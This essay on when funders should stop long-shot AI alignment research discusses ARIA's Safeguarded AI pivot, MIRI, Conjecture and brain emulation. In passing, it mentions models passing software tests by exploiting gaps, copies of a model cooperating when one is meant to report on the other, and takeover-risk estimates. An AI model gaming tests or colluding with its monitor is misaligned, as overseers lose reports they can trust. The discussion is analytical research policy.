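A stopping rule saves money only if the funder has not yet paid out the full grant. As an invented example, suppose a project has a 2% chance of a success worth 500 units. Its first stage costs 2 units and its second costs 18. A funder who commits to both stages at the start pays 20 units for an expected benefit of 0.02 × 500 = 10, an average loss of 10.

Now suppose the funder pays for the second stage only if the first reaches a milestone. As in the earlier example, 80% of agendas that will succeed reach it, as do 30% of those that will fail. The chance of reaching it is 0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.3 = 31%, so the expected cost falls to 2 + 0.31 × 18 = 7.58. The expected benefit falls only to 8, because the funder still backs 80% of eventual successes. The bet now has an expected net gain of about 0.4.

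When the first stage ends, the funder should continue if

chance of success > remaining cost / value of success

which here is 18/500, or 3.6%. Reaching the milestone raises the chance of success to 5.2%, so the funder pays for the second stage. Missing it lowers the chance to 0.6%, so the funder stops. The 2 units already spent don't appear in the formula, because the funder can't get them back either way.

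The result depends heavily on the milestone. This table uses the easy, moderate and hard milestones from the previous section:

| Plan | Chance of paying for stage two | Expected cost | Expected benefit | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to both stages | 100% | 20 | 10 | −10 |
| Easy milestone (98% and 95%) | 95% | 19.1 | 9.8 | −9.3 |
| Moderate milestone (80% and 30%) | 31% | 7.6 | 8 | +0.4 |
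| Hard milestone (40% and 2%) | 2.8% | 2.5 | 4 | +1.5 |

Staging with an easy milestone is almost as bad as not staging at all. The hard milestone does best, even though it would end 60% of the agendas that were going to succeed. But if a success is worth more than about 635 units, the moderate milestone becomes the better choice, and above about 3,100 units the funder should pay for the second stage even if the agenda misses the moderate milestone. An advocate could exploit this by raising the claimed value of success after a bad result, so the funder should fix that value in advance too.

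Staging also has drawbacks. If the review leaves a one-year gap between stages, and the deadline is five years away on average, the expected benefit under the moderate milestone falls from 8 to about 6.5, which eliminates the gain. Researchers may also take other jobs while they wait. Paying a team to keep working during the review is usually worthwhile.

The formula can also lead a funder to keep paying for a bad project. If researchers say that another 3 units would finish the job, the required chance of success drops to 0.6%, and paying looks sensible. If this happens six times, the funder has spent 18 units, though each payment looked sensible. When a project overruns its cost estimate, the funder should therefore also lower their estimate of its chance of success.

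### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The best-documented recent decision to stop part of a long shot is ARIA's, on Safeguarded AI, a programme it backed with £59 million. David Dalrymple, first author on the guaranteed safe AI paper, designed the programme and became its first director. Dalrymple's original thesis, from February 2024, proposed to show that powerful AI could do valuable work behind a gatekeeper that checked the AI's proofs.

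He divided the work into three parts, each meant to refute a common objection. The first would build tools for writing world models and specifications, because sceptics said nobody could specify safety in the real world. The second would use machine learning to train controllers that provably met a specification, because sceptics said this could never compete with ordinary AI. The third would deploy such a controller in an industry, because sceptics said nobody would use one.

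Dalrymple hoped success would also change how rival companies and governments saw their options. He thought they believed a safe path to advanced AI would take 30 years of research and offer about 3% of the economic value of unconstrained AI in the meantime. If the programme could convince them that the path would take less than 15 years and offer more than 5%, an agreement to follow it might be in each rival's interest. So the plan always needed a fairly late deadline.

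ARIA set aside £18 million for the machine-learning part and planned to give it all to one new non-profit. According to ARIA's *Funding opportunities*, a £1 million first phase would pay up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. The call for the second phase opened in June 2025, with a deadline of 1 October. Applicants had to find outside backers willing to commit at least £3.6 million if they won.

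ARIA then cancelled the award. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an ARIA interview from 28 November, Dalrymple said that every leading AI model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and that METR's measurements had also exceeded expectations. He stressed that he was responding to a trend across four or five models, not a single release. Many of the abilities the new organisation was supposed to develop now seemed likely to arrive soon without it.

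By then Dalrymple thought ARIA would more likely than not reject every applicant, but he says it hadn't occurred to him that ARIA could abandon the selection so close to the deadline. He mentioned his doubts to Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, and ARIA's chief technology officer, who asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed once he saw that this was a real option, and so did the chief executive when they called him. If the October deadline still applied, this conversation probably took place some weeks before the public explanation in November.

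ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools. Dalrymple wanted to extend them from the control of physical systems to software, hardware and groups of AI agents. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure. He gave two reasons for the change. Researchers get feedback on software much faster than on physical systems, which matters more when the deadline is close. And as AI takes on longer research projects, people need better tools for overseeing it.

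ARIA next changed the applications part, dropping a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as electricity grids but letting the existing projects run to their scheduled end. ARIA explains that the projects were meant to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than an open-ended chat service, and that the plan assumed companies might not make dangerous AI openly available. It says events have proved that assumption false.

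Ammann took over as director in spring 2026 from Dalrymple, who had led the programme for almost three years and stayed on as an adviser. In May she published a thesis in which AI agents write software along with proofs that it is secure, and people concentrate on checking the specifications. She put cybersecurity first because AI is making attacks easier and may also cut the labour that has kept verified software small. She still lists electricity grids, supply chains and medical devices as targets for when the tools improve. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

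By December 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets include software for containing AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. ARIA's programme page then listed no director, though it still carried the announcement of Ammann's appointment.

ARIA has also opened a rolling call for more projects, with quarterly reviews. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and outside specialists attack each system a team claims to have verified. ARIA may decide to fund nobody in a given quarter, so it can stop much more easily than it could in 2025.

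### A stop, a redirection or a new goal

ARIA stopped the machine-learning award mainly because it expected someone else to do the work anyway. That reason is convincing for the technical part of the award, since AI companies were already going to produce better models. But they were not going to create an independent non-profit with a board bound to serve humanity. Applicants could use up to 40 pages to describe how they would govern, finance and secure this new organisation, and up to 10 to answer the technical questions. Dalrymple did not explain in the interview why the organisational part had become less valuable.

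The change to the programme as a whole is closer to a new goal than ARIA suggests. ARIA describes the core mission as the same, and Dalrymple says his conviction in the vision is unchanged. ARIA also kept its theory projects, and its June 2026 list has 22 of them, including one led by Vanessa Kosoy. The original thesis had also mentioned making society more resilient, though as one benefit among several.

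When a programme changes its goal, a funder can ask whether success at the new goal would produce the benefit that justified the original grant. A verified firewall could stop an AI system from breaking into a power station, which would be very valuable, but it would do little to stop a company from training a misaligned system. Ammann has largely given up on timely international agreement to keep powerful AI behind gatekeepers, which was the main route to the original benefit. A funder who had valued the programme at, say, 3 basis points because of that route would have to redo the calculation.

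ARIA pivoted in response to the speed of AI progress and the behaviour of AI companies. It did not report that world models were impossible or that the proofs had failed. The pivot is therefore only weak evidence against guaranteed safe AI as a technical idea, and it doesn't confirm the doubts of a sceptic such as Dickson.

### MIRI and Conjecture

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has stopped a line of research because its leaders thought the idea had failed. It began the work in 2017, alongside agent foundations, and kept most of it private. At the end of 2020, MIRI announced in its yearly update that the research had largely failed, meaning that Yudkowsky and Soares no longer had enough hope in it to make it the main effort. Few organisations admit failure so frankly, but because of the secrecy, outsiders learned only that two people had lost hope and couldn't tell which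 ideas to avoid.

MIRI changed course again in January 2024, when its strategy update put policy first, public communication second and research third. This time, it changed because it now thought that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that its effort was better spent pushing for governments to agree to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than people. MIRI was still trying to prevent a catastrophe, but by a different method. ARIA, by contrast, kept working on formal verification but changed much of what it was for.

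Conjecture dropped several early directions before it settled on cognitive emulation. Leahy (2024), in *Conjecture*, admitted that most of what the company tried in its first two years had not worked, including interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. The first ideas for cognitive emulation came in late summer 2022, and in February 2024 Leahy wrote that the company was "all in" and had never been so certain of its path.

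Conjecture may since have dropped the agenda, but it does not seem to have announced this, and its web page *Cognitive Emulation* was still promoting the approach in August 2026 as the alternative to a risky default path. If the work has stopped, nobody outside Conjecture can tell whether the idea failed, customers wanted something else, or better language models made it unnecessary, so another funder considering a similar project has to guess the reason.

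### Stopping too early

The standard warning against giving up is the history of neural networks, the basis of today's AI. Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early network that could learn, in the late 1950s. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks with a single layer of adjustable connections can't compute some very simple functions, such as "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Funders and researchers lost interest, partly because of the book.

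The proof that single-layer networks cannot compute "exclusive or" was correct, and a funder could reasonably have stopped funding work on them as a result. But networks with more layers can compute it easily, and the field lacked a good way to train them. Researchers popularised one in 1986. The field went out of fashion again in the 1990s, and in 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began funding a small programme under Geoffrey Hinton. In 2012 Hinton and two students won a major image-recognition contest with a deep network, using far more data and computing power than earlier researchers had.

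The history of mRNA vaccines is similar. Katalin Karikó has described how the University of Pennsylvania demoted her in 1995, after she repeatedly failed to win grants for her research on mRNA. One serious problem was that injected mRNA caused inflammation. In 2005 she and Drew Weissman showed that changing one of the molecule's building blocks greatly reduced this reaction. Two of the main Covid-19 vaccines, which reached the public in 2020, use a modification of this kind.

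Because of survivorship bias, these cases don't show how often abandoned ideas deserve another chance. The vaccine came 25 years after Karikó's demotion, and Hinton's contest came more than 40 years after *Perceptrons*. Those late successes were still enormously useful, but an alignment agenda that revives 25 years from now may be too late to help.

There is a good case for keeping a few people on an idea after the main funding ends. The invented agenda that missed the moderate milestone has a 0.6% chance of success, and paying 18 units for its second stage would lose about 15 on average. Suppose the funder instead pays 0.5 units to keep a small team together. The team later finds the missing piece in 60% of the cases where the agenda can succeed, and reports a false breakthrough in 2% of the cases where it can't. If the funder pays for the second stage only after a reported breakthrough,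 the small team is worth about 0.8 units more than it costs. That gain disappears if the breakthrough takes five years and the deadline is five years away on average.

### Guarding against both mistakes

A stopping rule should make stopping the default, so that a project gets money for its next stage only if somebody makes a fresh case for it. At ARIA in 2025, the default was to finish the selection. The director already expected to reject everyone, but nobody proposed ending the selection until a chance remark prompted it. The tooling projects had a better arrangement. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, they would last 27 or 30 months, with a formal decision after the first 12 on whether to continue.

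It also helps if the career of the person deciding doesn't depend on the project's success. ARIA appoints programme directors for three years, with a possible extension of two. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) claims that the limit forces directors to cut projects that aren't working. That is plausible, but the claim comes from a recruitment article, and a new director might drop a slow project just because it was someone else's idea. Research that takes ten years would need the support of at least two directors in a row.

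The length of the review cycle has to fit the work. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, which presents ARIA's case for its cybersecurity call, defends the programme's eight-week cycles as a way to keep adjusting its ambition. Eight weeks suits verified software, where a team can finish a component and have someone attack it in that time, but it would be a poor fit for agent foundations.

For agendas that depend on a late deadline, the rule should specify which change in forecasts would trigger a review. Dalrymple's practice of waiting for a trend across several models is sensible, because forecasts can change a lot within a few months. If the trend is clear, the funder can put the work on hold and keep the theorists, who are cheap and hard to replace. If the director proposes a new goal, the funder should treat it as a new application and compare it with all other uses of the money.

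Before ending a programme because the idea failed, the funder should ask the researchers to write down which version of the idea failed and what discovery would revive it. For perceptrons, that discovery would have been a way to train several layers. Publishing this record takes little effort and lets others watch for the discovery.

A field with several independent funders is less likely to lose a good idea. Suppose five funders apply the hard milestone and judge the evidence separately, and each has a 60% chance of dropping an agenda that would have succeeded. All five will drop it only about 8% of the time. Independence also makes bad ideas more likely to survive. If each funder has a 2% chance of mistakenly continuing to fund a hopeless agenda, there is nearly a 10% chance that at least one will. The last funder supporting an agenda should therefore find out why the others left before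 paying for another stage.

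## What a failed long shot leaves behind

An agenda can fail and still leave something useful. The hypothetical $100 million programme counted 0.5 basis points for partial payoffs and 3 for full success. But if the research needed ten years regardless of funding, the figure for full success fell to 0.4, so partial payoffs would be most of what the funder was buying. Partial payoffs are also easy to claim, so a funder should check them as carefully as the main goal.

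### Testing a partial payoff

A partial payoff is real if somebody used the result and would have done worse without it. Finding out who used the result is usually easy, but knowing what they would have done otherwise is harder.

| What is left | Good evidence that it matters | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Usable components | Outsiders run them and had nothing as good before | A demonstration by the people who built them |
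| Concepts | Other researchers solve a problem with them | Citations in an introduction |
| Tools and data | Other teams rely on them after the funding ends | Downloads |
| Trained people | They do more for safety than they would have done otherwise | The number of people trained |
| Knowledge that a route is closed | Others drop their plans to try it | An announcement without details |

Counting trained people can be especially misleading. In the comments on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a LessWrong post, a commenter who appears to be Byrnes describes someone who left academic AI research for the MATS training programme, then returned to the same kind of research, for a higher salary, at a nonprofit presented as an AI safety organisation. The commenter thinks the research only brings dangerous AI closer, though he believes the person sincerely wants to help.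 A survey of MATS alumni would probably count this career move as a success.

Knowing that an idea doesn't work is worth whatever it saves other people. If two other groups would each have spent $10 million on the same idea, a convincing published failure could save them $20 million. MIRI's private research programme saved outsiders very little, because they never learned which ideas had failed.

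### What MIRI's theory left

MIRI published much of its earlier theory, so we can see who used it. Its best-known result is probably the logical inductor, which is far too slow to use. *Logical Induction* (2016) compares it to Solomonoff's theory of inductive inference, an ideal method of prediction that no computer can carry out. The inductor's value would therefore have to be as a concept that other researchers could build on.

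*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the work, lists several gaps. The algorithm has guarantees only in the long run and doesn't make decisions, even about what to think about next. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no upper limit on what a reasoner with limited computing power can do, and no useful estimate of how much computing a task needs. A theory that provided both might predict the results of some machine-learning experiments without anyone having to run them.

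*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) is about agents that repeatedly face choices, such as bets on the digits of pi, without being able to work out every relevant fact. It proves that a rational agent of this kind learns to value a lottery at its expected reward, even if the lottery only looks random. Demski worked at MIRI, so the paper is only partial evidence of use outside MIRI.

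Better evidence comes from a Google paper, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), which describes idealised agents that predict their own actions as well as their surroundings. Such an agent is guaranteed to learn to predict correctly if the truth is among the possibilities it considers. This condition is hard to meet when the agent's surroundings include a similar agent, because each must predict the other's predictions about it, and so on without end.

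Meulemans and colleagues get around this with reflective oracles, which MIRI researchers helped develop in 2015. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about what a program will do, even if the program can consult the same device. It avoids paradoxes by sometimes answering at random. The paper calls the construction a "landmark" and also adopts MIRI's idea of embedded agency, which treats an agent as part of the world it reasons about.

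The citation is substantive because the proof relies on the construction, which solves a problem the paper describes as difficult. But the people who used the construction work close to MIRI's own field. One of them, Marcus Hutter, developed the theory of ideal agents that the paper extends.

It is also unclear whether this use makes AI safer. In the paper's theory, two identical agents will cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The agents cooperate because each treats its own choice as evidence of what its copy will do. This could help AI systems negotiate, but a developer who uses one copy of a model to report on another would not want the copies to cooperate.

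A researcher who co-wrote the logical induction paper, and who also wrote the post on brain emulation, now thinks the paper "probably shouldn't have been published" because it might bring AGI closer. The algorithm is so slow that this seems unlikely to have happened. Still, a concept useful enough to spread beyond alignment research may also help people make AI more capable.

### Brain maps and verification tools

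Brain mapping produces data that scientists can use even if nobody ever emulates a person. Researchers have used the fly's wiring map to build models of its visual system, and they couldn't have guessed that wiring without the map. A study of mice found that the size of a synapse, the junction between two neurons, reliably predicts its strength, so a map may show how strong the connections are as well as which neurons they join.

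These are real benefits for neuroscience, but they help alignment only if someone uses the data for it, as Byrnes would like to. In his comments, he says human instincts, including compassion, depend on a few thousand groups of neurons, and that scientists carefully describe only about ten groups a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A map of the whole brain would help researchers choose which groups to study first, though it wouldn't by itself show which ones produce compassion. He thinks a basic human map might be ready in about 2040, or after 2050 if funding is poor, so this benefit also depends on a late deadline.

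Neuroscientists would make many of these maps anyway, so a funder contributes by getting a map made sooner or by paying for one that nobody else would fund.

ARIA's verification tools are meant to outlast the Safeguarded AI programme. They are open-source or permissively licensed by default, and Ammann expects other people to build the most important applications after the programme ends. She compares the most ambitious outcome to the relational model, the 1970 idea behind SQL databases. But she leaves open how to maintain, document and govern the tools once ARIA's funding stops. Lean and other proof systems already exist, so the payoff will be clear only if independent teams use ARIA's tools for something they couldn't have done nearly as well without them.

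In the 2025 interview with ARIA, Dalrymple said AI companies could use the tools as training material. A model can pass ordinary software tests by exploiting gaps in them, whereas a proof has to cover every case. Companies would get models that are better at proofs, and those models would make ARIA's tools more useful. He called this a win-win, but it would also help companies make their models more capable. If companies could easily find equally good training material elsewhere, the tools would add little to either the benefit or the harm.

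### Agendas that pay only on completion

Some research agendas produce benefits roughly in proportion to progress. A half-finished library of verified software still protects the people who use the finished half. By contrast, cognitive emulation, as Conjecture proposed it, looked much closer to all or nothing.

One commenter on Conjecture's 2023 cognitive emulation proposal said it had "massively" reduced their expectations of the company. They thought a small organisation is useful when it makes components that others can add to their own systems, as Conjecture had with its earlier interpretability work. They described cognitive emulation as "completely disconnected" from other work on AGI and safety, and thought it would have an impact only if Conjecture was extraordinarily successful.

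The same discussion contains a defence of the proposal on nearly the same grounds. People mostly don't know how to align AI, so a very different idea that isn't obviously bad deserves some credit. Research that will turn out either mediocre or extraordinary is attractive because others neglect it and because most great achievements come from such bets.

Others doubted that Conjecture could finish in time. One of them would have liked the project much more if it had started seven years earlier. Someone else replied that a rival team started sequencing the human genome almost seven years after the original project, used a different technology, and finished at about the same time.

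Neglect is a fair reason to look at an agenda, but being useful only if completed is not an advantage. If two neglected projects are equally likely to succeed and one would also leave useful tools, a funder should prefer that one. Neglect justifies favouring all-or-nothing projects only if they are so neglected that their successes cost less to fund.

Conjecture's secrecy also limited what others could reuse. Conjecture reviewed even the proposal under a policy on hazardous information before publishing it. But *A response to Conjecture’s CoEm proposal* argues that if a model with a new architecture existed, other companies would probably try to reproduce it even without a leak, and might not preserve its safety properties. Secrecy could therefore prevent most of the good spillovers and still allow some of the bad ones.

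### The case against brain emulation research

Unfinished work on whole brain emulation might be harmful. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* says that a faithful emulation of a person would help humanity a great deal. But it argues that researchers would learn to reproduce parts of what makes the brain intelligent long before they could reproduce a whole person. Other people could then enlarge those parts and train them into a powerful AI that lacks whatever makes human beings kind.

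The author expects a project to do harm if it gets between 5% and 95% of the way, and thinks a project that makes real progress will most likely end up in that range. In an invented example, a project has an 80% chance of getting nowhere, an 18% chance of stopping partway and raising the risk by 10 basis points, and a 2% chance of succeeding and lowering the risk by 50 basis points. On average, it would raise the risk by 0.8 basis points (1.8 of harm minus 1.0 of benefit).

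Researchers who lack data about the brain might fill the gaps with machine learning, which the author considers especially dangerous. It is easier to train a component that works than one that works like its counterpart in the human brain, so the system would become more capable but not much more humanlike. A sealed project might prevent leaks, but it would have to be very large and stay secret for years. Demand for what might leak already exists, since a company called Flourish has reportedly raised $500 million and hopes to discover the brain's core algorithm.

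The LessWrong memo on emulation estimates a much smaller effect. It assumes that neuroscience accounts for about 3% of AI progress and that $100 million would pay for about 7% of a year's relevant neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives 0.21% of a year, so the money would bring AGI forward by about 0.8 days, with low and high estimates of 0.2 and 4 days. Only two of the major AI advances it lists drew heavily on neuroscience, and the later one dates from 1989.

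The post's author agrees that few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI so far, but thinks this is because nobody has come close to emulating a brain. The danger would grow as the research began to work. A funder who expects a project to make very little progress can reasonably use the memo's figure, but one who gives it a good chance of success should also expect more harm than the historical average.

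Losing even one day may matter, because the expected benefit is so small. Suppose that an extra year before AGI would lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point (an invented figure). Losing 0.8 days would then add about 0.2 basis points of risk. By the memo's estimate, the same $100 million would remove only 0.03 basis points, about a seventh as much. On these estimates, the grant does more good than harm only if an extra year would lower the risk by less than about 0.14 percentage points.

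One commenter argued that leaks hardly matter because AI companies are progressing rapidly anyway and will build superintelligence unless governments stop them. The author answered that the case for emulation depends on brains being able to do something important that AI can't. If they can, a successful project would put that ability into a computer, where AI developers could copy it. Emulation research would also let people keep discovering powerful algorithms during a pause in AI development.

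Byrnes agrees that a project aimed at a full human emulation would probably be harmful, but he defends brain mapping. Many laboratories already study the cortex, so he thinks a whole-brain map would reveal little new about the cortex's learning algorithm. It could reveal much more about the instincts he wants to understand. He also argues that developers don't need a good reward function to build AGI, so publishing one would do little to bring AGI closer.

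The post's author is unsure about projects limited to mapping, but worries that a published map would make partial emulations easier. People have often claimed to be trading a little acceleration for a lot of alignment progress, and the author thinks the results have been bad and that grantmakers failed to foresee this. The author compares the choice to shopping at a used-car lot, where there is probably a good deal but the buyer can't tell which car it is. Byrnes considers this an overreaction, since a bad record is a reason to examine each argument sceptically rather than dismiss it unexamined.

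Much of the disagreement is about time. The author puts most of their hope in delaying AGI, while Byrnes doubts that anyone can delay it for long and wants to be ready when it arrives. A funder can therefore support mapping the brain regions behind human instincts without paying for a full emulation project.

### Why a grant can be worth less than nothing

Possible harm weakens the comparison between philanthropy and venture capital. *High-risk high-reward philanthropy* recommends spreading donations across risky projects, as venture funds do. In the data it cites, about 20% of the best funds' deals produce around 90% of their returns, and those funds lose money on a larger share of their deals than less successful funds do. It also compares doing good to prospecting for gold, since one South African basin has supplied over 30% of all the gold ever mined.

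The most that a shareholder or a gold prospector can lose is the stake. A commenter on the post points out that shares in a limited company generally can't be worth less than nothing, however much damage the company does, and that nobody can find a negative amount of gold. A grant for alignment research, however, can do harm beyond the lost money if it brings AGI closer, pays for a dangerous experiment or intensifies competition between AI companies.

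A project that is equally likely to lower the risk by 10 basis points or raise it by 10 has an expected value of zero. An investor who kept the gains but didn't pay for the losses would value the same gamble at 5, and a gamble with twice the spread at 10. Investors therefore have good reason to look for extreme outcomes. A philanthropist gains nothing from them unless the good ones are more likely or larger than the bad ones.

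A venture fund's failed investments also don't harm its successful ones, but a grant that brings AGI closer leaves every other alignment project the philanthropist supports with less time to finish.

### When advocates mention spillovers

The table shows a hypothetical $100 million programme and uses the 0.4 basis points that remained after the ten fixed years. Positive numbers are reductions in risk.

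| Outcome | Chance | Effect if it happens (basis points) | Expected effect (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full success | 0.04% | 1,000 | 0.4 |
| A useful tool for other safety researchers | 40% | 2 | 0.8 |
| Help for dangerous AI research | 10% | −5 | −0.5 |
| Total | | | 0.7 |

The tool contributes twice as much to the total as full success does, although its effect is 500 times smaller. Without it, the programme would do slightly more harm than good. If there is a 75% chance that somebody else would have made an equally good tool, the tool is worth only 0.2 basis points and the total falls to 0.1. If a separate team could make the tool for $20 million without the dangerous research, the funder should pay that team instead.

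Advocates have little reason to mention spillovers while success still looks likely, because success would be much more valuable. *Digital people could make AI safer* turns to spillovers after conceding that digital people are probably a long way off and have only a small chance of arriving before advanced AI, which counts against working on them. It suggests that the neuroscience involved might be useful much sooner, for example through devices that connect brains to computers and might help with alignment.

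That may be true, and it isn't dishonest to look for other benefits when the main one looks less likely. But somebody who wanted better brain–computer devices from the start would probably have funded work on those devices. An advocate trying to save a programme also tends to look harder for good side effects than for bad ones. A funder can guard against this by asking, before the first payment, for a list of expected spillovers, including harmful ones, and who would use each result.

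Ordinary safety research also leaves behind tools, data and trained people. *High-risk high-reward philanthropy* cites the essayist Brian Tomasik's suspicion that indirect effects may make up most of a charity's value as one reason to doubt that charities differ enormously in how much good they do. If he is right about research as well, a long shot's indirect effects are a reason to choose it only when they are better than those of the ordinary project the same money would have funded.

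## The charge that long shots are comforting distractions

An advocate who keeps finding new reasons to save a failing programme may just want to believe in it. A broader suspicion is that long shots in general comfort people more than they protect anyone. This suspicion combines three claims:

- **The psychological claim:** people believe in a programme because it gives them hope.
- **The opportunity claim:** the programme draws talented people away from work that would help sooner.
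- **The political claim:** the promise of a technical solution weakens the case for slowing AI down.

Any of these claims can be true without the others. A theorist who expects to fail gets little hope from the work but might still do more good working on something else. A hopeful theorist might have nothing more useful to work on, and politicians may never have heard of either theorist.

| Claim | What it assumes | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
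|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological | Confidence in the agenda depends on a need for hope, not on how the work is going | Estimates stay the same after bad news | Researchers lower their estimates or leave |
| Opportunity | The same people would switch to the other work, be good at it, and achieve more before the deadline | People who leave long shots do well at more urgent work | They take unrelated jobs, or the other work already has enough people |
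| Political | Decision-makers know about the agenda, expect it to succeed, and would otherwise support a slowdown | Politicians or company leaders cite the agenda when they oppose a slowdown | They oppose a slowdown for other reasons |

Nobody seems to have made the psychological or the political claim in print about a particular long-shot agenda. Liron Shapira, in *The Facade of AI Safety Will Crumble*, makes both about mainstream safety work. He thinks studying and modelling how AI systems behave is excellent for stringing regulators along and helping researchers sleep at night, but will be useless against superintelligence. One commenter on *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* did make the opportunity claim about a particular agenda, calling emulation a bad investment of time or money.

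*A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* argues that partial emulations would speed up dangerous AI. This is a separate charge, which could be true even if emulation researchers took no comfort in their work.

### Whether long shots give people hope

The people who work on long shots are often pessimistic about them, which suggests that they get little comfort from the prospect of success. Byrnes has concluded that both of his plans have severe problems, and Soares expects agent foundations to fail. MIRI announced that its private research had largely failed.

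Researchers might still take comfort from having something to do. Byrnes listed what he had learned during 2025 partly to keep his spirits up. But such comfort can help someone keep working without inflating their estimate of the chance of success, so it should not worry a funder much.

Hope can also result from the belief. Someone with good reasons to think an agenda might work will probably feel better about the future, so a survey showing that believers are hopeful would not establish which came first. A study that followed the same people over several years would be more informative, because researchers could see whether their confidence changed when the evidence did.

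### Political will or research

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) gives the fullest version of the opportunity claim. Segerie runs CeSIA, a think tank that talks to policymakers about AI risk, and he tells readers to discount his view for that reason. He writes about research in general and does not single out any long-shot agenda.

Segerie's main evidence is that companies and governments don't use the safety measures they already have. SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk, gave its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic. A company that copied every good practice from all its rivals would still get only 59%. He also says that no country requires companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, although experts have recommended it for years.

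He thinks this is because few powerful people understand the danger. By his estimate, most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. Only one of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI contained the word "takeover". A commenter searched for the idea instead of the word and found that about 7% of the submissions raised loss of control or something similar. Segerie replied that fewer than 1% discussed human extinction or disempowerment.

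Segerie concludes that an extra hour of advocacy does more good than an extra hour of research. He cites estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, who put the chance of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world carries on roughly as it is. Under a strong international agreement with a slowdown, Greenblatt first put the chance at 7% and later at 19%.

On the revised figures, an agreement would reduce risk by 26 percentage points. Advocates could match the original estimate for the invented $100 million programme, a reduction of 3 basis points, by making an agreement 0.12 percentage points more likely. They could match the 0.4 basis points that remained after the ten fixed years by making it 0.015 percentage points more likely. Nobody knows what either increase would cost, but $100 million of good advocacy could plausibly achieve it.

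However, part of the reduction in Greenblatt's estimate comes from using the extra time to apply technical safety work, so an agreement is worth less if researchers have nothing to apply. Segerie does not want research to stop, and he accepts that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence and that even a strong agreement might not be enough.

The staffing figures are also less relevant to long shots than they look, because they cover AI governance. Segerie reports about 3.6 researchers for every advocate in the United States, and would prefer equal numbers or even three advocates per researcher. The underlying count is 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, so moving about 73 policy researchers into advocacy would make the numbers equal without taking any mathematicians away from agent foundations. Segerie's reply to such worries is that technical people can learn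 advocacy and often do well on the right team. Some surely can, but a funder should compare what a particular theorist would achieve in each job.

One reader doubted that today's best practices would be enough. Segerie answered that measures such as incident reporting would also help people find out if they weren't. That is a good reason to adopt such measures, but finding out that current practices have failed doesn't provide a replacement for them.

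Advocacy may itself be a long shot, and campaigning for a treaty can comfort people too. Segerie cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. He infers that policymakers need to hear the same message many times from independent people. A sceptic could infer that most campaigns will fail, particularly since *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that Greenblatt helped write, depends on the United States and China reaching an agreement by 2029.

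Segerie comes closest to the psychological claim when he says that further study of risks people already understand "becomes a form of avoidance". He exempts open questions. How to align a superintelligence seems to be one, so his remark applies better to another report on DNA screening than to a theory of agents.

### Whether a promised solution delays a slowdown

*Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes a form of the political claim that applies to alignment efforts in general, which it calls the false sense of security problem. Some alignment work might lead people to think the risk is low, so that they don't take other steps to reduce it.

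Segerie's experience counts against the claim as it applies to long shots. Policymakers who have never had a serious conversation about the danger can't have dismissed it because of infra-Bayesianism. He does often encounter the belief that the people building AI must know how to make it safe. If that belief is delaying a slowdown, AI companies and their safety teams are probably far more responsible than any theorist.

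Governments also have reasons to lose interest that don't depend on confidence in alignment research. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* suggests changes of government, competing priorities and a stronger sense of competition. It contrasts Britain's "AI Safety Summit" in 2023 with the "AI Action Summit" in Paris in early 2025, where the American vice president, JD Vance, said he was not there to talk about AI safety. An article in Lawfare describes a similar change among the G7 countries, from concern about safety to messages about prosperity.

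A long shot could even strengthen the case for slowing down, because it gives governments a use for the extra time. ARIA's original plan for guaranteed safe AI included an international agreement, and according to the memo on brain emulation, most of the value of emulation comes in a world with a moratorium. An advocate of either agenda would undermine it by arguing against a slowdown.

The risk is that people come to think a slowdown makes sense only if it ends in a particular technical solution. Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop the race to superintelligence without assuming this. On the website for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the page *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* rejects waiting for a literal proof of safety, on the grounds that one is probably impossible even in principle.

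### Searching under the streetlight

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024) compares most alignment researchers to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight, because he can see there. He thinks they work on easy problems instead of problems that could plausibly decide whether humanity survives. If he is right, the charge of being a comforting distraction applies more to mainstream research than to long shots.

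He explains this mainly by selection, which doesn't require anyone to deceive themselves. Suppose 100 people start on hard problems and 100 on easy ones. Each year, 10% of those on hard problems and 70% of those on easy ones get results, and funders renew grants only for those who do. (These numbers are invented.) After two years, one person is still working on a hard problem and 49 on easy ones, so 98% of the field is working on easy problems, whether or not that work is useful.

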